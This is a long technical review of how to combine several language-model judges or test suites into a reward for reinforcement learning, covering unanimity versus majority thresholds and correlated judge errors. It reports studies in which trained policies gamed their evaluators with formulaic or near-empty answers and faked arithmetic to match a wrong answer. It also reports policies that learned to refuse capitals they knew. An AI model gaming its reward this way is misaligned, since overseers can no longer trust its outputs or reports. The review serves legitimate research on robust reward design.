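If false positives and false negatives are equally harmful, unanimity is best only when correct outputs are very rare. If a false positive is ten times as harmful as a false negative, unanimity stays the best rule until about 26% of outputs are correct. Sah and Stiglitz prove that, in general, a committee should require more approvals when the mix of projects is worse. A policy produces a larger share of correct outputs as it trains, so the best threshold should fall, as long as the verifiers' error rates stay the same.

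Unanimity also needs fewer verdicts than its strictness suggests, because a training program can stop checking an output at its first failure, just as a later reviewer in a hierarchy sees only the projects that earlier reviewers approved. When 10% of outputs are correct, the five verifiers give about 1.5 verdicts per output, compared with about 3.8 under a majority rule that stops as soon as the result is certain. Unanimity requires about 31 outputs for every correct one it rewards, while majority voting requires about 11, so each rewarded correct output takes roughly 47 verdicts under unanimity and 40 under majority voting. Most of the extra work under unanimity is therefore in generating outputs, though running the verifiers one after another also adds some delay.

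So far each reviewer has had fixed error rates. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose how promising a project must look before they approve it. Reviewers in a polyarchy chose stricter standards, because nobody rechecks their approvals and some of the projects they receive have already been rejected elsewhere. In one worked example, the polyarchy then earned more than the hierarchy whenever fewer than half of the projects were good, which reverses the usual advice for when most projects are bad. A developer who can adjust the judges' prompts can also change how strict they are, so a 1-of-n rule with very strict judges could do better than a unanimity rule with lenient ones.

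Sah and Stiglitz also argue that enough fallible reviewers can screen projects perfectly. An organization sends each project through several hierarchies, accepts it if any of them does, and then uses that whole arrangement as a single reviewer in a larger arrangement. In their account, only the cost of reviewing prevents perfect decisions, but this conclusion depends on the reviewers' errors being independent.

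### A shared part and a private part in each verdict

Li and Hai's basic model adds correlation through a single influence that all the judges share. For each output, it produces the verdicts in four steps:

1. Draw one number W from a standard normal distribution. Every judge shares this number.
2. Draw a separate number εᵢ from the same distribution for each judge i.
3. Combine them into a hidden score, Zᵢ = √ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ.
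4. Record a pass if the score is at or below a cutoff c, chosen so that the judge passes the right share p of such outputs overall.

The latent correlation ρ is the correlation between two judges' hidden scores. The judges err independently when ρ is 0 and all give the same verdict when it is 1. It can differ between correct and wrong outputs. It is larger than the ordinary correlation between verdicts. For judges that are right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.37, close to the 0.39 that Kohli measured among nine judges and converted into effective votes.

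For a given value w of the shared number, the judges' verdicts are independent, and each judge passes the output with probability

q(w) = Φ((c − √ρ · w) / √(1 − ρ))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below x. Suppose each judge passes 20% of wrong outputs and ρ is 0.6. At w = 0, a judge passes a wrong output 9% of the time. At w = −1 the figure is 46%, and at w = −2 it is 87%. A low value of W thus represents a wrong output that looks convincing to every judge.

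Three judges all pass a wrong output with probability q(w)³, and averaging this over W gives a false-positive rate of 6.4% under unanimity. Independent judges would have a rate of 0.2³ = 0.8%. Correlation always raises the rate above the independent product, because the average of the cubes of different probabilities is greater than the cube of their average. A few very convincing outputs account for most of the unanimous mistakes.

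The next table compares independent and correlated judges that are right 80% of the time on both correct and wrong outputs.

| Rule | Correct outputs that pass, independent | Correct outputs that pass, ρ = 0.6 | Wrong outputs that pass, independent | Wrong outputs that pass, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 3 | 99.2% | 93.6% | 48.8% | 36.6% |
| At least 2 of 3 (majority) | 89.6% | 83.0% | 10.4% | 17.0% |
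| All 3 (unanimity) | 51.2% | 63.4% | 0.8% | 6.4% |

When judges' errors are correlated, every voting rule performs more like a single judge, which passes 80% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones. Majority voting then passes fewer correct outputs and more wrong ones. Unanimity passes eight times as many wrong outputs as it would without correlation, but it also recovers many correct ones, as the panels in the computer-use and language-inference tests did.

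Each column averages to the single judge's rate, and Li and Hai prove that this holds for any number of judges and any pattern of correlation. The average loss of the n thresholds therefore equals the loss of following one average judge, so the best threshold never does worse than that judge, though a badly chosen one can.

### The error that remains with infinitely many judges

The same model shows how much a majority vote can gain from more judges. For a fixed w the judges are independent, so as their number grows, the share that passes an output approaches q(w). With very many judges, a majority vote passes the output if q(w) is above one half, which happens when w is below c/√ρ.

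For correct outputs that each judge passes 80% of the time, c is 0.84. With ρ = 0.6, the boundary c/√ρ is 1.09. W exceeds 1.09 in about 14% of cases, and in all of them an infinitely large majority rejects a correct output. If p is a judge's probability of being right, the general formula is

remaining error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Infinitely many judges thus reduce the error of a single judge only from 20% to 14%. Vasicek (2002), in *Loan portfolio value*, had derived a limit of this kind for losses on a large portfolio of loans exposed to one common factor.

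Lower correlation reduces error considerably. Li and Hai measured latent correlations mostly between 0.24 and 0.85 for pairs of open models from different families. For judges that are right 80% of the time, those two values leave an error of about 4% and 18%, respectively.

As the panel grows, a unanimity rule eventually rejects every output because at least one judge always objects. With nine of the correlated judges, it passes 46% of correct outputs and 1.9% of wrong ones. Raising the required share of passes lets fewer wrong outputs through but rejects more correct ones, and lowering it does the opposite. Li and Hai also prove that no rule based only on the votes can remove all error when the judges' errors are correlated on both correct and wrong outputs, so such judges cannot achieve Sah and Stiglitz's perfect screening.

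### How correlation changes the best threshold

Suppose that 25% of outputs are correct and both kinds of error are weighted equally, so κ is 3. With three independent judges, majority voting has a loss of 0.42 and unanimity a loss of 0.51. With a latent correlation of 0.6, the losses are 0.68 and 0.56, so unanimity becomes the better rule. In this example, correlation narrows the range of κ in which majority voting is best from 0.25–4 to about 0.54–1.84, so it can also favor the more lenient 1-of-3 rule when κ is low.

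If errors are more correlated on wrong outputs than on correct ones, unanimous approval can even be weaker evidence than near-unanimous approval. Take nine judges that are right 80% of the time, with independent errors on correct outputs and a latent correlation of 0.6 on wrong ones:

| Number of passes | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 8 of 9 | 30.2% | 2.4% | about 13 |
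| All 9 | 13.4% | 1.9% | about 7 |

Nine judges seldom all pass a correct output if their errors are independent, but they can easily all pass a wrong one that contains a convincing mistake. Requiring only eight passes then rewards more correct outputs and makes a rewarded output more likely to be correct. If 10% of outputs are correct, the 8-of-9 rule rewards more than three times as many correct outputs as unanimity, and 53% of the outputs it rewards are correct, compared with 44% under unanimity. Li and Hai show the same effect for nine judges that pass 75% of good items and 25% of bad ones.

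*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar effect in police line-ups. It assumes that in an unbiased line-up, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, while in a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect has a 50% prior chance of being guilty, the probability of guilt peaks at 94% after three witnesses have all picked the suspect. After ten, it is only 59%, because so much agreement suggests that the line-up was biased. The paper connects this with ancient Jewish law, under which the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant whom it unanimously found guilty.

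### Correlations among the 28 models

To measure real correlations, Li and Hai gave every model the same 1,557 items and asked for a one-word verdict, "approve" or "reject":

- **Facts:** 400 claims, each with a sentence of evidence that supports or refutes it.
- **Mathematics:** 400 worked solutions to grade-school problems, half of them with one planted arithmetic error.
- **Code:** 357 short programs, 157 of them with a planted fault that fails an official test.
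- **Truthfulness:** 400 questions with either a true answer or a common misconception.

Twenty of the models were open, with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. The other eight, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, ran on online services from their providers or other companies, with reasoning turned off. Each model judged every item four times, once at temperature 0 and three times at 0.7.

Repeated verdicts from one model had a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and taking a majority of three lowered the loss by only 0.001. For pairs of open models from different families, the correlation averaged 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. These averages are close, so a typical panel shouldn't show the reversal in which unanimity becomes weaker evidence. However, some pairs shared more errors on bad items, especially in facts and truthfulness.

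Choosing models from different families made no clear difference. Pairs from the same family had a lower average correlation on bad items (0.48, compared with 0.60 across families), but the groups also differed in size and ability, and Li and Hai found no reliable difference after adjusting for ability and subject.

Asking the judges to reason before answering had mixed results. Among 11 open models, the correlation on bad items fell by 0.19 in facts, 0.17 in truthfulness and 0.36 in code. The fall in code was only 0.12 for pairs that could be measured both with and without reasoning, and that could have been chance. The eight stronger models showed no clear change. Reasoning had slightly raised the correlation for Kohli's judges.

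Increasing the number of judges from 3 to 25 helped little. It lowered the loss from 0.245 to 0.194 in facts and from 0.527 to 0.458 in code, but raised it from 0.895 to 0.921 in mathematics, where many of the small models were close to guessing.

These correlations are quite uncertain. Li and Hai could not estimate correlations for judges that approved or rejected nearly everything. They also had to adjust about three quarters of the committees' correlation tables because the estimates for different pairs were inconsistent with one another.

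### Choosing thresholds in advance

Li and Hai then tested whether the measurements could help choose a voting rule. They estimated error rates and correlations on half the items, picked the threshold with the lowest predicted loss for each committee, and measured its actual loss on the other half. The committees had three to nine members, and κ ranged from 0.25 to 4.

| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss × 100 |
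|---|---|
| Always a majority | 60.25 |
| Lowest predicted loss, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Lowest predicted loss, using measured correlations | 50.77 |

Weighing errors by the loss they cause produced 82% of the total improvement, even under the false assumption that errors were independent. Modeling correlation lowered the loss by a further 1.73 units (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 2.33). It changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases, so many of those changes must have mattered little. Modeling correlation was more useful for predicting losses. On a scale where 1 means predicted and actual losses agree perfectly, the full model, which included correlation, scored 0.967, and the model that assumed independence scored 0.840.

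Part of the gain from weighing costs comes from knowing each judge's error rates, since the method used both. Li and Hai did not separate the two effects, and a majority can be the wrong rule for lenient judges even when κ is 1. The gain would probably also be smaller if κ were always close to 1. The best method improved on majority voting by 20% for committees of different models, but by only 2% for committees made of repeated verdicts from one model.

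A threshold gives every judge's pass the same weight, which can matter when only some judges share a weakness. Hossain and colleagues simulated two patterns of shared errors while filtering training data. Discounting agreement among judges with correlated errors helped when most judges shared errors, but when a smaller group shared a weakness, it was better to rank decisions by their support from judges outside that group. No fixed rule they tested was best in both cases, so they trained a program to choose a rule using 100 human-labeled examples. On their factuality datasets, the program always chose a plain majority.

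### What a training run would change

Li and Hai used fixed items, so no policy was adapting to the committee, and their held-out test items came from the same benchmarks as those used for estimation. Sah and Stiglitz noted in 1985 that the mix of projects depends on the rule for accepting them, because people develop the kinds of projects that are likely to win approval. Similarly, if a policy in reinforcement learning finds a kind of wrong output that several judges accept, both the false-positive rate and the correlation between judges on wrong outputs can rise, and a threshold chosen before training may no longer be the best one.

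The error weights in κ are also hard to set for training because the loss weights every false positive equally, even though an exploitable one can do far more harm than a random one. A developer could re-estimate the error rates and correlations as training proceeds, but Li and Hai's experiments don't show how often this would be necessary or whether the updated threshold would produce a better policy.

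## Training against four evaluators with a shared weakness

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) rewarded a small model for answers that other language models judged correct. Unlike Li and Hai, they gave the model a long time to adapt to its judges, continuing training well after its accuracy had peaked.

### One evaluator, then four

The policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters, and the problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. An evaluator received each problem and solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes", rather than a pass or fail verdict. This reward is 0 when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls. Training used a variant of GRPO with groups of six solutions, which subtracted the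 group's mean reward from each solution's reward but did not divide by the standard deviation.

At first the policy evaluated its own solutions, using its current parameters. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost as fast as in runs that used the answer key. When Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic. Some kept repeating the final answer, and others stated that no other answer was logically possible. The researchers compare the evaluator's acceptance of these solutions to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever a question suggests.

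In one example, a customer has ordered $15 worth of food and needs to reach $18 for free delivery, so the correct answer is 3. The policy gave the answer 12 before doing any work. It then added up the order as $18 and wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12 to match its earlier answer.

Rentschler and Roberts then used four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed versions of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo, which come from three other developers. The reward was the average of the four log-probabilities. It rose more smoothly than before, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had again found stock forms of argument that most of the evaluators scored highly even when the answer was wrong. The evaluators came from four model families, but their weaknesses were less diverse than that suggests. The policy had already learned to exploit itself as an evaluator, and in a separate experiment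 with SmolLM3 as the only evaluator, accuracy had started to decline.

Putting the true answer into the evaluation prompt for a small fraction of the training problems worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable with answers for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly with answers for 1%. The policy's input did not include these answers or indicate which problems had them, so using a trick on any problem risked a low reward.

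The form of the reward probably explains why 1% was enough. An evaluator that compares a wrong answer with the true one might give "Yes" a probability of 0.001, for a reward of −6.9. On the other problems, solutions that all fool the evaluator get nearly equal rewards, close to 0. Without division by the standard deviation, the few checked problems can dominate the update. In the planted-error experiments, which used pass/fail rewards, a correct checker was needed in half of the training steps to prevent collapse.

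### Averaged log-probabilities as soft unanimity

Averaging log-probabilities is closer to unanimity than to a majority vote. Adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, and if the evaluators were independent, the product would be the probability that all four answer "Yes". One very low probability therefore pulls the whole reward down. The following table compares a solution that gets a high probability from three evaluators and a low one from the fourth with a solution that gets a fairly high probability from all four.

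| Rule | Probabilities 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | Probabilities 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (above 0.5 counts as a pass) | Pass | Pass |
| Unanimity | Fail | Pass |
| Average probability | 0.745 | 0.6 |
| Average log-probability | −1.16 | −0.51 |

The average log-probability favors the second solution, as unanimity does, but it also rewards partial progress while one evaluator still rejects the output. Raising that evaluator's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 0.58 to the reward, while raising the other three from 0.99 to 1 adds less than 0.01. The policy therefore gains most by raising the lowest probability. A strict unanimity rule gives no reward until every evaluator passes the output, so the policy has to find such an output by chance.

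A graded reward also keeps changing the policy after it has learned to solve the problems. If an honest correct solution gets a "Yes" probability of 0.95 and a formulaic one gets 0.999, the formulaic one receives a slightly higher reward. With a pass/fail threshold of 0.5, both would receive a reward of 1, so training would not favor the formulaic solution.

Rentschler and Roberts tested neither a strict majority rule nor a strict unanimity rule. Their run shows that a soft form of unanimity can fail, but not whether a strict one would have lasted longer. They report that "most" evaluators endorsed the faulty arguments, so at least one may sometimes have objected.

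In 2023, researchers compared lenient and strict ways of combining scores from reward models, which learn from human preferences to score outputs. Taking the lowest score in a panel corresponds to requiring unanimity. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, explain that averaging lets a policy exploit a single faulty member, while taking the lowest score prevents this as long as at least one member does not overrate the output. They combined five reward models, mislabeled a quarter of the training preferences, and selected the best of up to 12,500 answers. Selecting from more answers eventually gave worse results with the average, but not with the lowest score. In reinforcement learning, preventing this decline with the lowest score also required a small KL penalty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*,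 instead found that the lowest score worked less well than the average or the median. Panels reduced exploitation in their experiments, especially when the members were pretrained separately, but did not eliminate it. For example, assistants overused formulaic answer formats that all the reward models rated highly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members share a bias, enlarging a panel that averages their scores leads to the policy that is best according to the biased score.

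### How training moves errors into a shared region

Most wrong answers pass some verifiers and fail others, but a few kinds pass all of them. These earn a reward every time, so training makes them more common. The verifiers' errors then become more correlated, even though the verifiers have not changed.

Suppose that five verifiers all accept the same 5% of the policy's wrong answers, which form a shared region. Each verifier accepts the other wrong answers independently 20% of the time. Under unanimity, the false-positive rate is

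0.05 + 0.95 · 0.2⁵ = 5.0%

A majority of five accepts 5.8% of the wrong answers outside the region, so the rate under majority voting is

0.05 + 0.95 · 0.058 = 10.5%

The next table shows what happens as training moves more wrong answers into the shared region. Effective votes come from the formula that Kohli used, applied to the verdicts on wrong answers.

| Wrong answers in the shared region | Majority passes | Unanimity passes | Effective votes | Wrong answers with a split verdict |
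|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5% | 5.0% | 3.0 | 64% |
| 50% | 52.9% | 50.0% | 1.4 | 34% |
| 90% | 90.6% | 90.0% | 1.2 | 7% |

At the start of training, requiring unanimity gives less than half the false-positive rate of majority voting, but by the end the two rates are almost the same. A developer who measured the correlation between verifiers before training would have concluded that the panel was worth three independent verifiers, though by the end it was worth barely more than one.

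Unanimity may even speed up the policy's shift to the shared region. An answer in that region always earns a reward of 1. If each verifier independently passes 80% of correct answers, a correct answer earns 0.94 on average under majority voting but only 0.33 under unanimity. Switching from correct answers to the shared region therefore raises the average reward by 0.06 under majority voting and by 0.67 under unanimity. Correlated verdicts on correct answers would narrow this difference.

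The two rules also produce different false positives from the start. Under majority voting, 48% of the wrong answers that earn a reward come from the shared region, and the rest are scattered, so their effects on the policy largely cancel out. Unanimity rewards fewer wrong answers, but 99% of them come from the shared region and push the policy in the same direction.

### Adding a verifier that sees the flaw

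Unanimity has a clear advantage if a developer can find an additional verifier that lacks the shared weakness. Suppose 90% of wrong answers have moved into the shared region, and the developer adds a sixth verifier that rejects everything there and otherwise behaves like the others. A majority requires four passes out of six, so the five original verifiers outvote the new one in that region, and 90.2% of wrong answers still pass. Under unanimity, the new verifier can veto these answers, and almost no wrong answers pass. To achieve this under majority voting, the developer would need five verifiers that reject answers in the shared region, one for each that passes them.

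The sixth verifier can help even if it's imperfect. If it catches 80% of the answers in the shared region, unanimity passes 18% of wrong answers. If it misses answers at random, the policy can't learn to produce the missed ones reliably. If the missed answers have something in common, they form a smaller region that all six verifiers accept, and training can move the policy there. The sixth verifier also vetoes some correct answers. If it passes 80% of correct answers, independently of the other five, the panel's true-positive rate falls from 33% to 26%.

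Verifiers can also tend to reject the same correct answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested this in training with a strict 3-of-5 majority. The policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered short factual questions and received 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". To teach the policies to abstain when unsure, Yue and Vance made the verifiers strict enough that the panel accepted only 35% of the untrained policies' answers.

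At that strictness, the judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included twelve of this kind that the policy already answered correctly. The panel rejected eleven of those answers for Qwen and ten for Llama. After training, Qwen refused to name 85% of the former capitals it had known and Llama refused 95%, although none of these test questions had appeared in training. Single judges of the same strictness had caused similar refusal rates, 53% to 82% for Qwen and 89% to 98% for Llama. The policies trained with single judges still knew most of the capitals they refused to name. When Yue and Vance prevented them from writing "I don't know", they gave the right capital in at least 90% of those cases.

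The panel separated correct answers from wrong ones better than any of its members did, so its overall accuracy did not reveal this problem. Voting could not correct a mistaken rejection that most of the judges shared. Switching to unanimity with the same judges would have made the problem worse, since a unanimity rule rejects everything that a majority rejects and more. A less strict version of the panel rejected only two of the twelve answers for Qwen and four for Llama, but Yue and Vance did not train a policy with it.

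### What disagreement between judges can't reveal

A developer might watch for disagreement among the judges as a warning of exploitation. In the shared-region example, this signal would be misleading, because split verdicts on wrong answers fall from 64% to 7% just as the rewards become nearly worthless.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. It models each judge's score as the output's true quality, plus an offset for the prompt, plus an error that depends on the output. If an output's true quality were higher by some amount and every judge's error on it were lower by the same amount, the scores would be identical, so no calculation based on the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. Four judges that all give an answer 9 out of 10 may be right, or they may all be overrating an answer that deserves a 4.

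Telling these cases apart requires either outside information, such as the true answers that Rentschler and Roberts supplied, or an assumption about the errors, such as the one CARE makes about shared influences.

Disagreement measures only the part of the error that the judges do not share. Suppose that each judge's error has a shared part with variance C and an independent private part with variance U, and that the prompt offsets are the same for every judge. For n judges,

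variance of the average error = C + U / n

expected disagreement = U · (n − 1) / n

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores around their mean. With four judges, C = 0 and U = 4, the average error has a variance of 1 and the disagreement is 3. With C = 3 and U = 0.4, the variance is 3.1 and the disagreement 0.3. The second panel disagrees a tenth as much, but the variance of its average error is three times as high.

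Afrin and Shihab also derive how much a search can exploit these errors. A program generates K candidate answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the errors average zero and large ones are no more common than in a normal distribution, the winner's score exceeds its true quality, on average, by no more than

√(2 · v · log K)

plus the average prompt offset. Here v is the variance of the average error, and the logarithm is natural. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates: going from 100 to 10,000 multiplies it by only 1.4.

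Adding judges lowers the bound only by lowering v. If the judges' errors have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, adding more judges can't reduce v by more than half. At that limit, the panel's bound for 10,000 candidates is the same as a single judge's bound for 100.

The formula concerns averaged scores, so it does not apply directly to majority or unanimity votes. It also assumes that the errors still average zero as the search proceeds. A policy that learns to produce answers that exploit the judges' shared weakness violates this assumption, because the judges increasingly overrate its outputs. Afrin and Shihab state that their guarantees do not cover training in which the policy changes and this assumption fails.

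They also compared ways of combining five real judges that scored 32 solutions to each of 120 GSM8K problems. Choosing the solution with the highest average score gave a correct solution to 12 problems, choosing the one with the highest minimum score gave 13, and using the best single judge gave 9. These differences are too small to rank the rules, partly because only 3% of the solutions were correct.

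Disagreement is more informative when some judges are left out of the reward. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy against one reward model, agreement among a larger set of reward models fell, and it was lowest between models that had been pretrained separately. Disagreement from a held-out judge can therefore be a warning sign if that judge does not share the weakness the policy exploits. If the same judge is added to the reward, training rewards the policy for removing the disagreement.

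### Which shared weakness a policy finds

Judges from several developers share some weaknesses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a collapsed training run in which the policy's answers had shrunk to short opening phrases without a solution, and the judge kept accepting them. The researchers then tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba, and all of them accepted some near-empty answers, though at very different rates. The judges had been given the reference answer, so providing one does not guarantee that a judge will compare the response with it. Asking a judge to reason first and taking a majority of five of its verdicts reduced these errors in some tests and increased them in others.

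The same researchers trained new judges partly on 20,000 near-empty answers labeled as wrong, and these judges rarely accepted such answers. Under a unanimity rule, adding one of them to a panel of susceptible judges could block near-empty answers that the others would accept.

As with the planted triggers, a weakness does harm only if the policy produces outputs that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which weakness a policy will exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

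exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

A pattern's exposure is the number of rewards it is expected to earn per training step at the start of training. Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy in 36 main runs against seven judges. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of those runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Predicting the first pattern from the judge's acceptance rate alone would have been right in only six.

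All the exploitation happened on hard prompts. Few other outputs earn a reward there, so GRPO gives a trick that passes about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy prompt. Requiring unanimous agreement would probably have a similar effect, because ordinary answers would also earn rewards less often.

The original policy almost never produced the patterns, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it to produce them. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which weakness a policy exploits first than of whether it would find one without help.

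They tested only single judges, but the formula extends to a panel if we replace the judge's acceptance rate with the voting rule's. Suppose the policy produces 256 outputs per step. Pattern A appears in 4% of them and fools each of three judges independently half the time. Pattern B appears in 1% and fools all three judges together 90% of the time.

| Rule | Exposure of pattern A | Exposure of pattern B |
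|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| All three | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Under majority voting, the policy would probably exploit pattern A first. Unanimity reduces A's exposure by three quarters but leaves B's unchanged, so the policy would be more likely to exploit B, the shared weakness, first. In the main runs, the policy exploited no pattern with an exposure below about 1.9. If that threshold held here, unanimity would protect against A but not against B.

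Blocking one known weakness may only delay exploitation. In two more runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated earlier training but automatically rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

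## Requiring every test or checklist item to pass

The verifiers on the panels described so far all judge whether an output is correct. A suite of unit tests also returns several verdicts on one program, but each test checks a different requirement. For example, a program that should return the median of a list might be tested on lists of one, three, and four numbers. With four numbers, it has to average the middle two. A program that sorts the list and returns one middle element passes the first two tests but fails the third.

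A majority rule would reward a program that passes two of three correct tests, even though the failed test proves the program wrong. If one of three judges rejects a proof, however, that judge may be mistaken.

### Why working tests favor unanimity

A test checks a necessary condition if every correct program passes it. When all the tests in a suite do this, the suite has a true-positive rate of 1, however many tests it contains. Adding another such test can reject only wrong programs, so J never falls. By contrast, five independent judges that each pass 80% of correct outputs would unanimously pass only 33% of them.

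A rule that requires fewer passes accepts the same correct programs as unanimity, plus some that have failed a working test, so it is never a better filter than unanimity, however the two kinds of error are weighted. Unanimity also can't make rewards rarer than a perfect verifier would, because every correct program still earns one. Unanimity can still train a worse policy in special cases. In the planted-error experiments, a checker that accepted fewer near misses did more harm because the ones it still accepted all erred in the same direction.

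### When a test is defective

A defective test may expect the wrong output, use an input outside the task's specification, or set too short a time limit, and so fail correct programs every time. Under an all-pass rule, one such test can deny a reward to every correct solution of a task, no matter how many programs are sampled. If the test expects a wrong output, only programs that produce that output can earn a reward.

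This problem is more likely in large suites. If 1% of tests are defective, independently of one another, a suite of three has no defective tests 97% of the time, but a suite of 105 has none only 35% of the time. The defect rate can be much higher among tests written to repair weak suites. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of coding tasks in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the reference solution.

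Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy for defective tests. Requiring 104 of 105 passes tolerates one such test, but when all the tests are correct, it also rewards programs that fail on a single unusual input. A developer can instead run several known correct programs against the suite and inspect any test they fail.

### Training on leaky tests

Test suites also err by missing faults. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang measured how this affects training, with the hypotheses and main analysis fixed in advance. The study trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small open model for code, on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. Some runs rewarded programs that passed all the original tests, about three per task. Others used about 105 automatically generated tests per task instead. Each suite had five runs of 400 steps, and everything else was the same.

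The policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward. On 292 held-out tasks, scored with the larger suites, they ended only 0.20 points behind, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind. The interval was well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set beforehand. But both groups of policies improved by only about two points on these tasks, so the interval is still consistent with the leaky tests having reduced the gain by about a third.

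The share of false positives stayed about the same. Before training, 15.3% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the larger suite, compared with 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last.

Zhang classified all 2,821 of these programs and confirmed real errors in 48%. Most of the others failed because of defective extra tests, invalid inputs, differences in output conventions, or resource limits. The larger suite also missed some faults, since 1.4% of the programs it rewarded failed the smaller, original suite.

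Equal rewards can't fully explain why the policy didn't exploit the leaks. Zhang points out that a wrong program that passes gets the same advantage as a correct one in its group, so GRPO doesn't favor the wrong one. But the same was true of the planted trigger "python", which ruined training.

A more important difference is probably that no single trick worked on many tasks, whereas "python" worked everywhere. On the 77 training tasks that an audit had flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The largest persistent source of confirmed errors produced 55 wrong programs, all different. A mistake that one task's tests miss is unlikely to earn a reward on another.

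The errors also existed before training. Zhang sampled new programs from three untrained models and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. For nine of the eleven most persistent kinds of error, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among the trained models' false positives.

Training sometimes pushed the model in the wrong direction. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive. That share did not grow over 400 steps, or over 800 steps with two other small models. The 800-step test was sensitive enough to be convincing for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, but for Llama-3.2-1B it would have missed a rise of about four points more often than not.

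These results cover small models and short problems, and a stronger policy might find a trick that works across many suites. The audit that flagged leaky tasks needs only 16 programs per task from the untrained model. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives during training. Repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of the false positives, although some of the repairs would be to the extra tests.

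### Learning only from failures

A training method can rely more on failures than on passes if one failed test proves a program wrong but passing every test doesn't prove it right. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) go as far as giving passing outputs no direct reinforcement. They first measured how much passes and failures differ in reliability, using solutions by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to programming problems, logic puzzles and competition mathematics.

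| Tasks and verifier | Rejected solutions that are wrong | Passed solutions that are wrong | Wrong solutions that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (code), public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (code), public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| CodeContests (code), public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles), constraint checks | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics), the model's own check | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

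The 100% figures assume that the tests and constraints are free of defects. On TACO, the public tests have a J of about 0.88, yet almost two thirds of the solutions they pass are wrong. These TACO figures imply that only about 6% of the model's solutions were correct, so the small share of wrong solutions that passed outnumbered the correct ones.

The method, called NOPO, processes each prompt as follows:

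1. The policy writes 16 solutions, and the verifier sorts them into passes and failures.
2. The update makes each failed solution less likely. The push weakens once the policy gives that solution a lower probability than the starting model did.
3. The program multiplies the push by the share of solutions that passed. With four passes out of 16, for example, each failure gets a quarter of the full weight.

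Passing solutions gain probability only because the failures lose it. A failure shows the policy what to avoid but not what to do instead, and the weighting addresses this weakness. The weight is zero if every solution fails, since the group contains no better alternative, and if every solution passes, there are no failures to make less likely. Uniform groups therefore provide no signal, as in GRPO, and the method doesn't solve the problem of rare rewards.

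The main measure was the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. Averaged over the five sets of tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 52.9% with NOPO and 48.9% with GRPO, up from 46.9% before training. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the scores were 52.1% and 48.3%, up from 44.9%. GRPO did better in only one of the ten comparisons, mathematics with Qwen3-8B. In that case the verifier caught just 9% of wrong solutions, so NOPO had few failures to learn from.

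The advantage depends on how many attempts the user allows. These are Qwen3-4B's scores on CodeContests:

| Training | One attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

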